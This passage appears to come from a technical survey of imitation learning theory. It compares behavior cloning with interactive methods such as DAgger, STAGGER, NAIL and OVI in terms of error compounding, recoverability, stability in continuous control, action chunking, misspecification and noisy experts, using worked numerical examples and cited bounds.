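They choose r = H^(−1/(n+1)) and k = H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Up to constants and logarithms, M is then H^(1/(2n+2)), and both the loss and the number of questions are at most of order H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For example, if we ignore these factors and take n = 1, L = 1 and H = 1,000,000, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 32 times, and each disagreement changes what happens next with probability at most 0.001. The chance that any of them changes what happens next is therefore at most about 3%, and the expected loss is at most about 32,000 rewards out of a million.

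This agent makes harmful errors at a rate of about MLr/H per step, which falls slightly faster than 1/H and so achieves the rate that linear growth requires. It does this by asking before it acts, which the learners in Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound could not do after training.

The guarantee becomes very weak as the number of dimensions grows:

| Dimensions n | Order of growth | Loss as a share of H, for H = 1,000,000 | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
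|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | H^(7/8) | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | H^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures also omit constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recordings to help, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

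Besides local generalization, the result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that isn't too flexible. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every pattern of choices. It also requires that the distribution of the next state is never too concentrated on a few states, so that the environment can't keep sending the agent to exactly the states it gets wrong. The other version drops this condition but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes on the worst sequence of states.

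### What similarity has to do

Local generalization is the main reason the agent stays out of traps. Suppose the mentor turns left in one state and right in another, and turning right in the first state would certainly lead into a trap. In that first state, the next-state distributions for turning left and turning right do not overlap, so their distance is 1, and the two states must be at least 1/L apart. The same bound holds for any two states where confusing the mentor's actions would certainly be fatal. When r is less than 1/L, the agent cannot make such a mistake, though it can still make mistakes that are fatal with a small probability.

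Whether the margin exists depends on how the states are described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that simply recorded the size would violate the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. Whoever designs the description must therefore already have captured, in some form, where small differences become dangerous.

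The agent must correctly measure how far the current state is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know L or the full description. A car that measures distance only by position and speed would treat an icy bend as familiar if it had asked about the same bend on a dry day, so it would not ask and would have no sign that anything was wrong. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem.

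In Rajaraman and colleagues' environment, similarity between states can't help the agent, because the expert's action in each state is unrelated to its action in any other, and every wrong action leads into the trap. All the states therefore have to be at least 1/L apart, and an agent that keeps r below this distance has to ask about each one. It eventually runs out of new states if there are finitely many, but if there are infinitely many it may never be able to stop asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a small VC dimension and well-spread states are not enough to avoid catastrophe without local generalization.

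## Stability in continuous control

Actions such as steering angles and motor torques are real numbers, and a clone almost never outputs exactly the number the expert would have chosen. Its disagreement rate is then 1 on any set of states, so bounds such as μHε are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this with a learner that sees n exact samples of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but in the worst case its expected rate of inexact answers is 1 for every n.

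With real-valued actions, the imitator's performance depends on how small deviations from the expert develop over time. Rounding every action to a grid would make exact matches possible, but it adds a small error at every step. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), these errors can accumulate without limit unless the environment damps them strongly enough.

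### One number to keep at zero

Let the state be a single number x that updates at each step to x′ = ax + u, where u is the action. The expert plays u = −kx, so x′ = rx under the expert, where r = a − k is the growth factor.

Suppose a learner has the right gain k but adds a constant error e to every action. The learner and the expert both start at 0, and the expert stays there. If the learner's deviation is d, then one step later it is d′ = rd + e. If r is between 0 and 1, the deviation rises towards the fixed point e/(1 − r). If r = 1, it grows by e on every step, and if r > 1, it grows exponentially.

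With a reward of 1 − |x| per step (or 0 once |x| exceeds 1) and e = 0.001, the learner loses:

| Growth factor r | H = 100 | H = 200 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 4.95 | 19.9 | 1,500 |
| 1.1 | 61 | 161 | 1,961 |

The learner disagrees with the expert at every step in all four rows. The loss grows nearly linearly with the horizon for r below 1, and quadratically for r = 1 until the deviation reaches 1. For r = 1.1, the learner has lost control after about 50 steps.

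### Open-loop, closed-loop and incremental stability

An environment is open-loop stable if disturbances die out when the actions are fixed in advance. In the example, this requires a to lie between −1 and 1. An environment and a policy are closed-loop stable together if disturbances die out while the policy keeps reacting to the state, which requires a − k to lie between −1 and 1. With a = 1.2 and k = 0.7, a − k is 0.5, so the system is closed-loop stable but not open-loop stable.

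Incremental stability compares two trajectories with each other instead of comparing one with a resting point, so it also makes sense for a car on a winding road. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of it. For any two trajectories x and y with action sequences u and v, there must be constants C ≥ 1 and r < 1 such that

‖xₜ₊₁ − yₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C·rᵗ·‖x₁ − y₁‖ + C·Σₖ rᵗ⁻ᵏ·‖uₖ − vₖ‖,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. The effect of any difference, in the starting state or in an action, fades exponentially. For closed-loop stability, u and v are disturbances added to the policy's own actions.

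This differs from the contraction of state distributions, because two exactly known positions that start a millimetre apart have total variation distance 1 even as the gap between them halves at every step. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Unlike μ, incremental stability does not depend on reward. If one car stays a metre ahead of another, their trajectories never converge, but the gap might not reduce either car's reward.

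### The learner's loop

For cloning to work, the learner's own closed loop has to be stable, because in the performance difference lemma on the expert's states the learner acts after each mistake. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's by e at one step. If the learner's closed loop is stable, the resulting states differ by at most Ce, then Cre, then Cr²e and so on. If no reward changes faster than the state and action do, and the learner's action changes at most L times as fast as the state, these differences add up to a loss of at most e(2 + L)C/(1 − r). Simchowitz and colleagues therefore obtain

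imitation gap ≤ (2 + L)·C/(1 − r)·δ,

where δ is the learner's total action error over an episode, measured on the expert's states. If the average error per step is fixed, δ is proportional to H and the bound is linear. The factor in front of δ plays the part of the learner-side recovery cost, now per unit of action error.

A learner can be unstable even when the expert it imitates is stable. With a = 1.2 and k = 0.7, the expert halves any deviation at each step. A clone with a gain of 0.1 instead multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at each step, or by about 13,800 over 100 steps. The clone's loop, 1.1x, is the expert's stable loop, 0.5x, plus a disturbance of 0.6x. The expert's stability limits the effect of a bounded disturbance, but this disturbance grows with the deviation it causes.

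If the expert starts at 0 and stays there, every gain fits its recordings perfectly, just as every choice in s₂ does in LOOP.

Exponential growth also greatly reduces the benefit of accuracy. At a growth factor of 1.1, a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 after 73 steps, and a deviation of 0.000001 reaches it after 145, so a thousandfold improvement adds only 72 steps. By contrast, in version C of the road, making mistakes a thousand times rarer lets the car drive about a thousand times farther before it falls into the ditch.

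### Varying the strength of stability

Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, remove the danger of an unstable clone by allowing only policies whose closed loops are stable in a suitable sense. This lets them study how the strength of stability affects the amount of data needed. Their test family has one adjustable number p > 0:

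x′ = x − ηx|x|ᵖ/(1 + |x|ᵖ) + ηu.

Here η is a small step size and u is the disturbance. Far from 0, the system pulls x back about as strongly as a stable linear system. Close to 0, the pull weakens, more so for larger p. Under a constant disturbance of 0.0001, x settles about 0.01 from 0 for p = 1 and about 0.046 for p = 2, compared with 0.0002 in the limit p = 0.

Tu and colleagues bound the number of recordings that constrained cloning needs to keep its total action error, on its own states, below a tolerance δ. For contracting systems the number is of order q/δ², where q is the effective number of parameters in the policy class, and it does not depend on H at all. For the test family it is of order

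q·H^(2p(2+p)/(1+p))·δ^(−2(1+p)).

Doubling the horizon multiplies this number by about 1.3 for p = 0.1, by 8 for p = 1 and by 40 for p = 2. It grows more slowly than the horizon only if p is below about 0.28. These are upper limits, so weaker stability may not always require more data. Tu and colleagues ran experiments on this family and on a simulated four-legged robot, and report that the data requirements followed the predicted pattern.

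The complete independence from H is partly due to the setup. All the policies output 0 at the resting point, and a contracting system approaches that point exponentially fast, so late steps add almost no error. A robot that has to keep moving would continue to make new errors.

### Exponential errors in a stable environment

Tu and colleagues' learner knows how the environment responds to actions, so it can in principle check whether a policy is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues study a learner that has only recordings of the expert, and prove that its errors can grow exponentially even if both the open-loop environment and the expert's closed loop are stable.

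At the center of the proof is a pair of environments that look identical in the recordings. The state has two coordinates, x and z, and the actions u and v push on them separately. With one choice of their parameter, and with rounded coefficients, the environments are:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.125x + 0.19z + u | −0.97x + 0.19z + u |
| Next z | −0.19x + 0.75z + v | 0.75z + v |
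| Expert's u | −1.125x − 0.19z | 0.97x − 0.19z |
| Expert's v | 0.19x | 0 |

1. Both environments are stable when left alone. In environment 1, x would grow by itself, but a positive x pushes z down, and z then pulls x back.
2. Both experts bring x to 0 in one step and let z shrink by a quarter per step. In this part of the state space, the recordings contain only states with x = 0, where both experts play u = −0.19z and v = 0. The learner can't tell which environment it is in.
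3. A learner that copies this response cancels the influence of z on x. In environment 1, it has removed the only thing that held x in check.
4. The learner still has to choose a response to x, say u = cx − 0.19z. The growth factor of x is then 1.125 + c in environment 1 and c − 0.97 in environment 2. Keeping the first below 1 requires c to be below −0.125, and keeping the second above −1 requires c to be above about −0.03. No c does both. The best compromise has a growth factor of about 1.047 in size, which multiplies a deviation by nearly 100 in 100 steps.

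A learner that did nothing would be stable in both environments, but it would fail to imitate the expert's response to z. The full construction also needs something to push x away from 0, so some episodes start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated smooth function that the learner can only estimate.

The theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state, whose average action varies smoothly with the state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Such a policy can have a total action error of order δ on the expert's states, where δ falls as the number of recordings grows. But for every learning method that returns such policies, there is an environment and expert in the family for which the expected loss is at least of order 1.05ᴴ·δ, up to a cap that depends on the policy's smoothness. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at H = 100 and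 about 17,000 at H = 200.

This result is consistent with the general bound εH² for cloning, because ε in that bound is the rate of inexact matches, which can be 1 here. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so a better training objective can't remove the problem. Knowledge of the environment could remove it, because the learner could then restrict itself to policies that stabilize the environment.

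Simchowitz and colleagues also trained cloned policies on their construction. As training went on, the policies' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their error when run in the environment rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy because they left the environment's own stability intact.

The restriction to simple policies matters. Suppose x′ is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth fixed response makes deviations grow in at least one case, but a policy that sets u to −1.1x on one step and 1.1x on the next brings x to 0 within two steps in both. Such policies don't always help when the environment is not open-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow like 2ᴴ·δ, until it reaches a constant, for every learning method and every kind of policy. Their construction needs more dimensions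 for longer horizons, about 43 for H = 100.

### What open-loop stability makes possible

Zhang and colleagues show that the same distinction determines whether action chunking is enough. A chunking policy observes the state, predicts several actions and executes them all before observing the state again.

A scalar example shows why this can help. Let x′ = 0.9x + u, and suppose the clone wrongly plays u = 0.2x, so x grows by a factor of 1.1 per step when the clone observes the state at every step. Suppose also that the clone predicts x will halve at every step. If a chunk starts at state x, the clone then plays 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. These actions soon become small, and the environment's own factor of 0.9 dominates. A chunk of four actions multiplies the deviation by 0.95, and a chunk of eight by 0.64. After 96 steps in chunks of eight, the deviation has shrunk to about 0.5% of its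 original size, while observing the state at every step has multiplied it by about 9,400.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in open-loop stable environments, long enough chunks keep the total squared deviation from the expert within a constant factor of the squared action error on the expert's states. The factor does not depend on H, and the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants describing the environment and the policy. They assume that the predicted actions come from a policy that is stable under its own model of the environment, as in the scalar case, even if that model is wrong.

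Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-dimensional version of environment 1, using 100 expert trajectories of 64 steps. They trained clones with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions, without forcing them to satisfy the theorem's stability assumption. All the clones reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶, but the errors of the one-action clone, which took a new observation at every step, still grew exponentially when it ran. Chunking reduced this growth.

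If the environment is not open-loop stable, deviations can grow during a long chunk. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that simple chunking badly hurt performance. In such environments, the demonstrations must show how the expert reacts to deviations. In the scalar example with a = 1.2, one small push away from 0 would reveal the expert's gain of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations, but record the action the expert intended. If the expert's closed loop is stable and everything is smooth enough, the squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared action error on this mix of demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise. On HalfCheetah, with episodes of 300 steps and strong enough noise, cloning performed about as well as DAgger.

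Whether an environment is open-loop stable also depends on what counts as an action. Many robot policies output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Zhang and colleagues point out that this controller makes the environment open-loop stable with respect to the policy's actions. HalfCheetah has no such controller. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the controller's gain, which sets how strongly it corrects towards the target, as a variable that affects how cloning errors spread.

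A higher gain corrects old deviations faster but passes on more of each new error in the target, so it isn't always better. Suppose the controller closes a fraction g of the distance to the target on each step, so that any old deviation is multiplied by 1 − g. If the targets contain independent random errors, the typical position error settles at √(g/(2 − g)) times the typical target error. This ratio is 0.23 for g = 0.1 and 0.58 for g = 0.5.

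The success of chunking on real robots is only weak evidence about stability, because chunking also changes what a policy can represent. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies that choose one action at a time from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, these delayed policies did at least as well as chunking. This result is consistent with the scalar case, where a delay of two steps or more makes the clone's pushes small enough for the deviation to shrink. But Lazzati and colleagues also found that the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from an observation ten steps old, so the delay also helped the policies fit the data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) also reports that making the demonstrations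 depend only on the current state narrowed the gap between chunked and ordinary policies.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this confusion in a test on a simulated robot arm. They generated the demonstrations with a trained policy that received the full state as input and always took the same action in the same state. Carrying out slightly longer chunks still raised the success rate sharply, whereas predicting more actions without carrying them out made much less difference.

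## How the policy class and the cost of expert labels change the answer

Even beside a cliff, the loss from cloning need not grow quadratically with the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that it grows at most linearly in every environment, traps included, under three conditions. The expert must always take the same action in the same state, the problem must be realizable, and the learner must use parameter sharing, meaning one policy for all time steps instead of a separate one for each. With N recordings and a policy class Π of |Π| policies, the imitation gap is then at most of order

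H·log|Π|/N.

The recoverability constant μ does not appear in this bound.

The training method is ordinary cloning with log loss. For each recorded state, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives the expert's action, so it is zero only if the policy is certain to take that action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

### Counting whole episodes

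The argument for εH² starts from the disagreement rate per step. The linear bound comes from looking at whole episodes, and a simplified version of the proof takes four steps:

1. Let q be the probability that, in an episode driven by the expert, the learner would have chosen differently at least once.
2. This probability is the same when the learner drives. Expert and learner act identically until their first disagreement, so any episode without a disagreement is equally likely under both.
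3. In those episodes the learner earns what the expert earns. In the others it loses at most H, so the gap is at most qH.
4. A policy with a given q agrees with all N recordings with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−qN). The chance that any policy with at least this q does so is therefore at most |Π|·e^(−qN), which equals δ when q = log(|Π|/δ)/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits the recordings perfectly has a gap of at most H·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

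Realizability guarantees that at least one policy in the class, the expert's own, fits perfectly. In this simplified version, any loss that reaches zero only at perfect agreement works. Foster and colleagues instead measure the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes. Their constant is about eight times larger, but their approach extends to experts that choose actions at random.

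The result is compatible with the εH² bound. Suppose H = 1,000 and the clone disagrees with the expert in one episode out of 1,000. If it disagrees at only one step of each such episode, ε is one in a million and εH² is 1. If it disagrees at every step of those episodes, ε is 0.001 and εH² is 1,000, but the loss is still at most 1 because the other 999 episodes contain no mistakes. The older analysis combines two properties that no clone can have together: the high ε of clustered mistakes and the high damage per mistake of isolated ones.

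Isolated slips also become easier to detect as episodes get longer. A policy that slips on a fraction ε of steps disagrees with about εH actions in each recording, so N recordings are enough to rule it out once εHN is well above 1. The error rate that remains after training therefore falls as 1/H, which is the rate needed for total error to grow linearly with H when one slip can trap the learner.

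The theorem limits how fast the worst-case loss grows, but a particular clone's loss can still depend heavily on the environment. If one episode in 1,000 contains a single mistake, a clone in version A of the road loses 0.001 on average, while a clone in version C can lose up to 1. The bound also requires log|Π| to stay fixed as H grows, which fails if longer tasks require more complicated policies. The bound is consistent with the exponential growth proved for real-valued actions, because in that setting the learner estimates a smooth function that no finite set of recordings determines exactly.

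### One rule or a separate rule for each step

Parameter sharing matters because it keeps the policy class small. With S states and A actions, there are Aˢ ways to assign one action to each state, so log|Π| is S·log A. If the learner may choose a different rule at every step, log|Π| is SH·log A. With 10 states, two actions, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the simplified bound gives:

| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
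|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| A separate rule for each step | 7.0 | 693 |

The bound in the second row is of order SH²·log A/N, so it grows quadratically with the horizon H. It matches the SH²/N lower bounds of Rajaraman and colleagues up to a factor of log A. In their constructions, the expert's rule changes from step to step.

Suppose the expert in the environment with the hidden recovery action used the same rule at every step. A rare state, with probability 1/(N + 1) per draw, would be missing from all of the roughly NH recorded steps with probability only about e^(−H). A state would have to be about H times rarer to stay hidden from the learner. The learner would then meet an unrecorded state with probability of order S/N per episode and lose at most H each time. The gap would be of order SH/N, even if the learner never found the way out of the bad state.

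Rajaraman and colleagues had already found this pattern for linear experts in their paper on the value of interaction. A linear expert scores each action by a weighted sum of d known features and takes the highest-scoring action. If the weights differ from step to step, cloning's gap is of order dH²/N, up to logarithms. A learner can achieve dH/N when the weights are the same at every step, by treating the sequence of H states as one input and counting its answer as wrong if any action is wrong. Foster and colleagues extend the rate that is linear in H to arbitrary policy classes and show that the usual log loss achieves it.

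Parameter sharing also changes what an interactive expert can add. Foster and colleagues analyze a version of DAgger that uses log loss and trains a separate policy for each step. Ignoring logarithms of H, the upper bounds are:

| | Cloning | Interactive imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, log\|Πₜ\| at each step t | H·Σₜ log\|Πₜ\|/N | μ·Σₜ log\|Πₜ\|/N |
| One shared policy | H·log\|Π\|/N | μH·log\|Π\|/N |

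With separate policies, interaction replaces a factor of H in the bound with μ. With a shared policy, the interactive bound is better than cloning's only if μ is below 1. Foster and colleagues give a two-state problem with μ = 1 on which every learner has a gap of order H/N, so no interactive method can avoid this limit in general. They also point out that nearly all practical work uses parameter sharing.

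### Experts that choose at random

The theorems depend on recoverability again when the expert randomizes. Suppose an expert picks one of two rooms at the start, each with a probability near one half, and stays there. One room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, but the learner does not know which is which. To be safe, it has to copy the expert's probabilities. With 10,000 recordings, its estimate of these probabilities is typically off by about 0.005, so in an episode of 1,000 steps it can lose about 5 in expected reward. If the horizon doubles, so does this loss, and the learner needs four times as many recordings to bring it back to 5.

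The number of recordings needed to keep the loss fixed therefore grows quadratically with H. For a given number of recordings N, the loss grows only linearly with H, but adding recordings shrinks it as 1/√N instead of 1/N. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, even with three states, two actions, two candidate policies and an expert who answers questions during training.

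If the expert chooses a room again at each step, always with the same probabilities, each choice affects only one reward, and the learner sees 1,000 choices per recording instead of one. The typical loss is about 0.16, and doubling the horizon requires only twice as many recordings to keep it there.

The difference lies in how much luck matters in a single choice. Foster and colleagues bound the gap, up to logarithms, by

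√(σ²·log|Π|/N) + H·log|Π|/N,

where σ² adds up, over all steps, the average of (Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a))² for the expert's own random actions. In the first example σ² is about H²/4, and in the second it is about H/4. If no action changes the expert's expected return by more than μ̃ in either direction, σ² is at most μ̃²H, and the required number of recordings grows linearly with H. This constant is the absolute-value version of μ. It enters the theorem itself, and it helps ordinary cloning, with no interaction at all.

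### Paying for labels one at a time

The comparison between cloning and interactive imitation also depends on what the expert charges for. Foster and colleagues count episodes, so an interactive expert who labels all 1,000 states of a run counts the same as one recording. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy at once. With a realizable expert that takes one fixed action per state, they prove that n labels give a gap of at most about

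μH·log|Π|/n.

μ appears in this theorem even though the policy is shared across steps. To compare the bound with cloning's, suppose a recorded state–action pair costs 1 and an interactive label costs c, and let R be the maximum reward in an episode. For the cost of n interactive labels, one could record cn/H episodes of H steps each, which gives cloning a bound of order RH·log|Π|/(cn). The interactive bound is smaller by a factor of R/(cμ).

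With R = 1,000, μ = 5 and c = 3, this factor is about 67. If log|Π| is 10 and the target gap is 10, STAGGER needs about 5,000 labels, which cost as much as 15,000 recorded pairs, while cloning needs 1,000 recordings containing a million pairs in total. The advantage disappears once a label costs 200 times as much as a recorded pair. In version C of the road, μ is as large as R, so the interactive bound is not better for any c ≥ 1.

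These are ratios of upper bounds, so the actual reduction in labels may be quite different. The comparison also ignores the effort of running the policy. STAGGER requests one expert label per run, so 5,000 labels require 5,000 runs, which may be easy in a simulator but infeasible on a robot that can break.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated walking and running tasks, Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with 1,000 steps per episode and neural networks as experts. Over ten runs, it matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which were easier. Li and Zhang suggest that interaction would still be worthwhile for Walker2D at c = 3. A saving of a half or two-thirds is much smaller than a factor of 67, but they did not measure μ here, and their theorem does not cover real-valued actions, which these tasks use.

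Li and Zhang also combine recordings with questions to the expert in WARM-STAGGER, which keeps only the policies that agree with a set of recordings and then asks questions as before. In their example, an expert walks along a cliff edge and sometimes steps onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a resting place that has only one action leading out. Cloning never learns that action because the expert never goes there, and STAGGER keeps falling off the cliff until it learns how to act on the edge. With S states, either method alone can still lose a reward of order H after the expert has demonstrated or labeled on the order of HS states. The combined method needs only about S/H recordings, up to logarithmic factors, and a few questions to match the expert exactly.

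Because of the cliff, μ is of order H in this example, so one would not predict from the general bound μH·log|Π|/n that questions help so much. They do because the recordings cover the irreversible part and the questions cover the recoverable part.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The linear bound for cloning also depends on realizability. In a misspecified problem, all the available policies are imperfect, and selecting one by its total step-by-step mistakes can produce a bad policy.

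Suppose a car has only two policies to choose from. One copies the expert perfectly except in fog, which covers 1% of trips, and steers wrongly throughout those trips. The other copes with fog but slips at random on 0.5% of the steps it begins on the road. With H = 1,000:

| | ε on the expert's states | Episodes with a mistake | Loss in version A | Loss in version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in fog | 0.010 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
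| Slips at random | 0.005 | 99% | 5 | 802 |

As in windy LOOP, cloning selects the policy that makes half as many mistakes, which here is the one that slips at random. That policy is the right choice in version A but a terrible one in version C, and more recordings would only make cloning more likely to select it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem for language models and for imitation in general. They compare the learner's and expert's distributions over whole episodes using squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the best policy in the class is at squared distance D from the expert, minimizing log loss can produce a policy at squared distance of order HD, even with unlimited data. This result does not depend on the constant μ, since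 a small distance over whole episodes keeps the learner's expected reward close to the expert's under every reward function. Recoverability matters only for interpreting the result, because it determines how much harm the chosen policy does, as in the table.

The factor of H can be removed by comparing pairs of policies on whole episodes with a bounded score, so that a few disastrous episodes cannot outweigh the rest. But this method has to search for the policy that scores best against each candidate, which is impractical for large classes. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that fits the policy one step at a time, including some interactive methods, has a worst-case factor of at least order H. In their example, however, D is only 2^(−H). At H = 100 that is about 10⁻³⁰, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The factor for log loss matters more because it also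 arises for ordinary values of D.

A learner can also find out which mistakes do the most harm by practicing in the environment. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, the algorithm GUITAR learns a reward function that separates the expert's behavior from the learner's, then improves the policy by trial and error under that reward. It starts its practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so it does not have to search the whole environment. With unlimited demonstrations and enough practice, the remaining gap to the expert is at most H·κ. Here κ measures how much more a policy could gain on the expert's states if it could choose actions freely rather than only as the policy class allows, in the worst case over learned policies and rewards.

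The theorem does not assume that μ is small, and its proof needs no interactive expert. But the bound is linear only if κ stays fixed as H grows, and κ can be as large as H. Suppose every policy in the class has probability ε per step of slipping into a ditch it cannot escape. Each slip loses a reward of order H, so κ is of order εH and the bound is again of order εH². The condition on κ therefore implicitly requires a form of recovery by the learner.

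Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *To Distill or Decide?* that misspecification matters in practice. They trained experts that saw the full state of a simulator, then had them teach learners that saw only the last three observations. The tasks were to make a two-legged walker run and to make a simulated dog and a humanoid walk. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each horizon and task. They scaled the rewards so that an episode's total was at most 1, so a loss proportional to H on this scale corresponds to quadratic growth in the original units.

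In Song and colleagues' experiments, cloning's loss rose strongly with the horizon and DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks with learners that could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Song and colleagues offer recoverability as a likely explanation for DAgger's advantage, but they did not measure μ, and it does not appear in their theorems.

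Their theory does explain when missing information does lasting harm. Suppose a sensor shows the wrong state with probability δ at each step. If the environment is deterministic, earlier observations soon reveal the true state, and an ideal learner's total error stays of order δ however long the episode is. If the state changes at random, old observations may not help identify the present state. The learner can then make a new error at every step, and its behavior over an episode of H steps differs from the expert's by an amount of order δH.

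### Experts that slip

In the settings above, the learner tries to match the expert that produced its data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert whose intended action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner sees the noisy actions but has to match the expert without the noise.

Recordings can then become almost useless over long horizons. Suppose two candidate policies differ only at the last step, and any earlier slip leads into a trap. The learner can tell which candidate is right only from a recording with no earlier slip, and such recordings make up a fraction (1 − η)^(H−1) of the total. With η = 0.2, that is about one in 800 for H = 31 and one in four billion for H = 100. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings a learner needs can grow as fast as (1 − η)^(−H), even if it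 knows the noise exactly and the intended expert is deterministic.

An interactive learner can reach the last step by itself and ask there. The answer is still noisy, but asking again on later runs averages out the noise. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm for known noise, NAIL, needs at most of order

H²·log|Π|/((1 − η)²·g²)

rounds to bring the squared distance between episode distributions down to g. If the intended expert is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on single wrong actions, another of their algorithms needs a number of rounds that does not depend on H, even when the noise is unknown.

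None of these theorems contains μ. But the exponential growth is a worst case, and lasting slips illustrate how it arises. In version A of the road, a noisy expert is back on the road at every step and steers correctly 80% of the time, so a few recordings are enough to learn which way to steer.

The experiments also involve errors that last. In one, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate results. At each token, the noisy teacher had a 0.2 probability of making its first error, after which every remaining token was corrupted. Two versions of NAIL still reached perfect accuracy, but cloning and standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores text the student has written, learned nothing. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest.

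In standard distillation, the student samples each token at random, while in NAIL, the other interactive method, it always takes its most probable token, as it will after training. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the teacher sampled so randomly that it solved none. One version of NAIL still taught the student to solve some, but students trained with the other methods solved none.

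### Interaction without recovery

Interaction can help even when the horizon is too short for errors to compound much. Suppose several actions are equally good in every state and the expert picks among them by an arbitrary rule. Behavior cloning has to learn that rule, which may differ in each of thousands of states, while a learner given the set of good actions could ignore it.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this idea into an algorithm called OVI. The learner does not need a policy class that contains the expert's policy. It needs a class of action-value functions that contains the expert's Q. OVI trains one step of the episode at a time:

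1. It runs the policies it has already trained for the earlier steps, and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches.
2. From the class, it picks the value function under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most.
3. It shifts the learner towards actions with higher values under that function, and repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.

The class of value functions contains the expert's true Q, so a learner that does nearly as well as the expert under every function in the class also does nearly as well under the true Q. The performance difference lemma, applied on the learner's states, then implies that the learner's total reward is close to the expert's. The number of expert queries grows with the logarithm of the number of value functions and does not depend on the size of the policy class.

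A learner cannot achieve this from recordings alone. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems (H = 2), with a class of only two value functions, in which every offline learner needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. A quadratic penalty could hardly matter over two steps, and μ appears in neither theorem. OVI's guarantee depends more steeply on the horizon than those for cloning and DAgger.

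They also tested OVI in four standard control environments. The expert network had two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Each method got ten expert episodes or ten rounds of labeling, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest size. DAgger and OVI had the same kind of access to the expert on the learner's own states, so that access alone does not explain the difference.

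Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which DAgger has such an advantage. The expert chooses its first action by a random rule that is very hard to learn, but the correction needed at the second step is simple. A cloned policy must learn the hard rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a handful of episodes. Recovery is essential here, but DAgger's advantage arises because the correction is much easier to represent than the first rule, and it does not depend on episodes lasting longer than two steps.

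## Measuring recoverability in simulators and language-model agents

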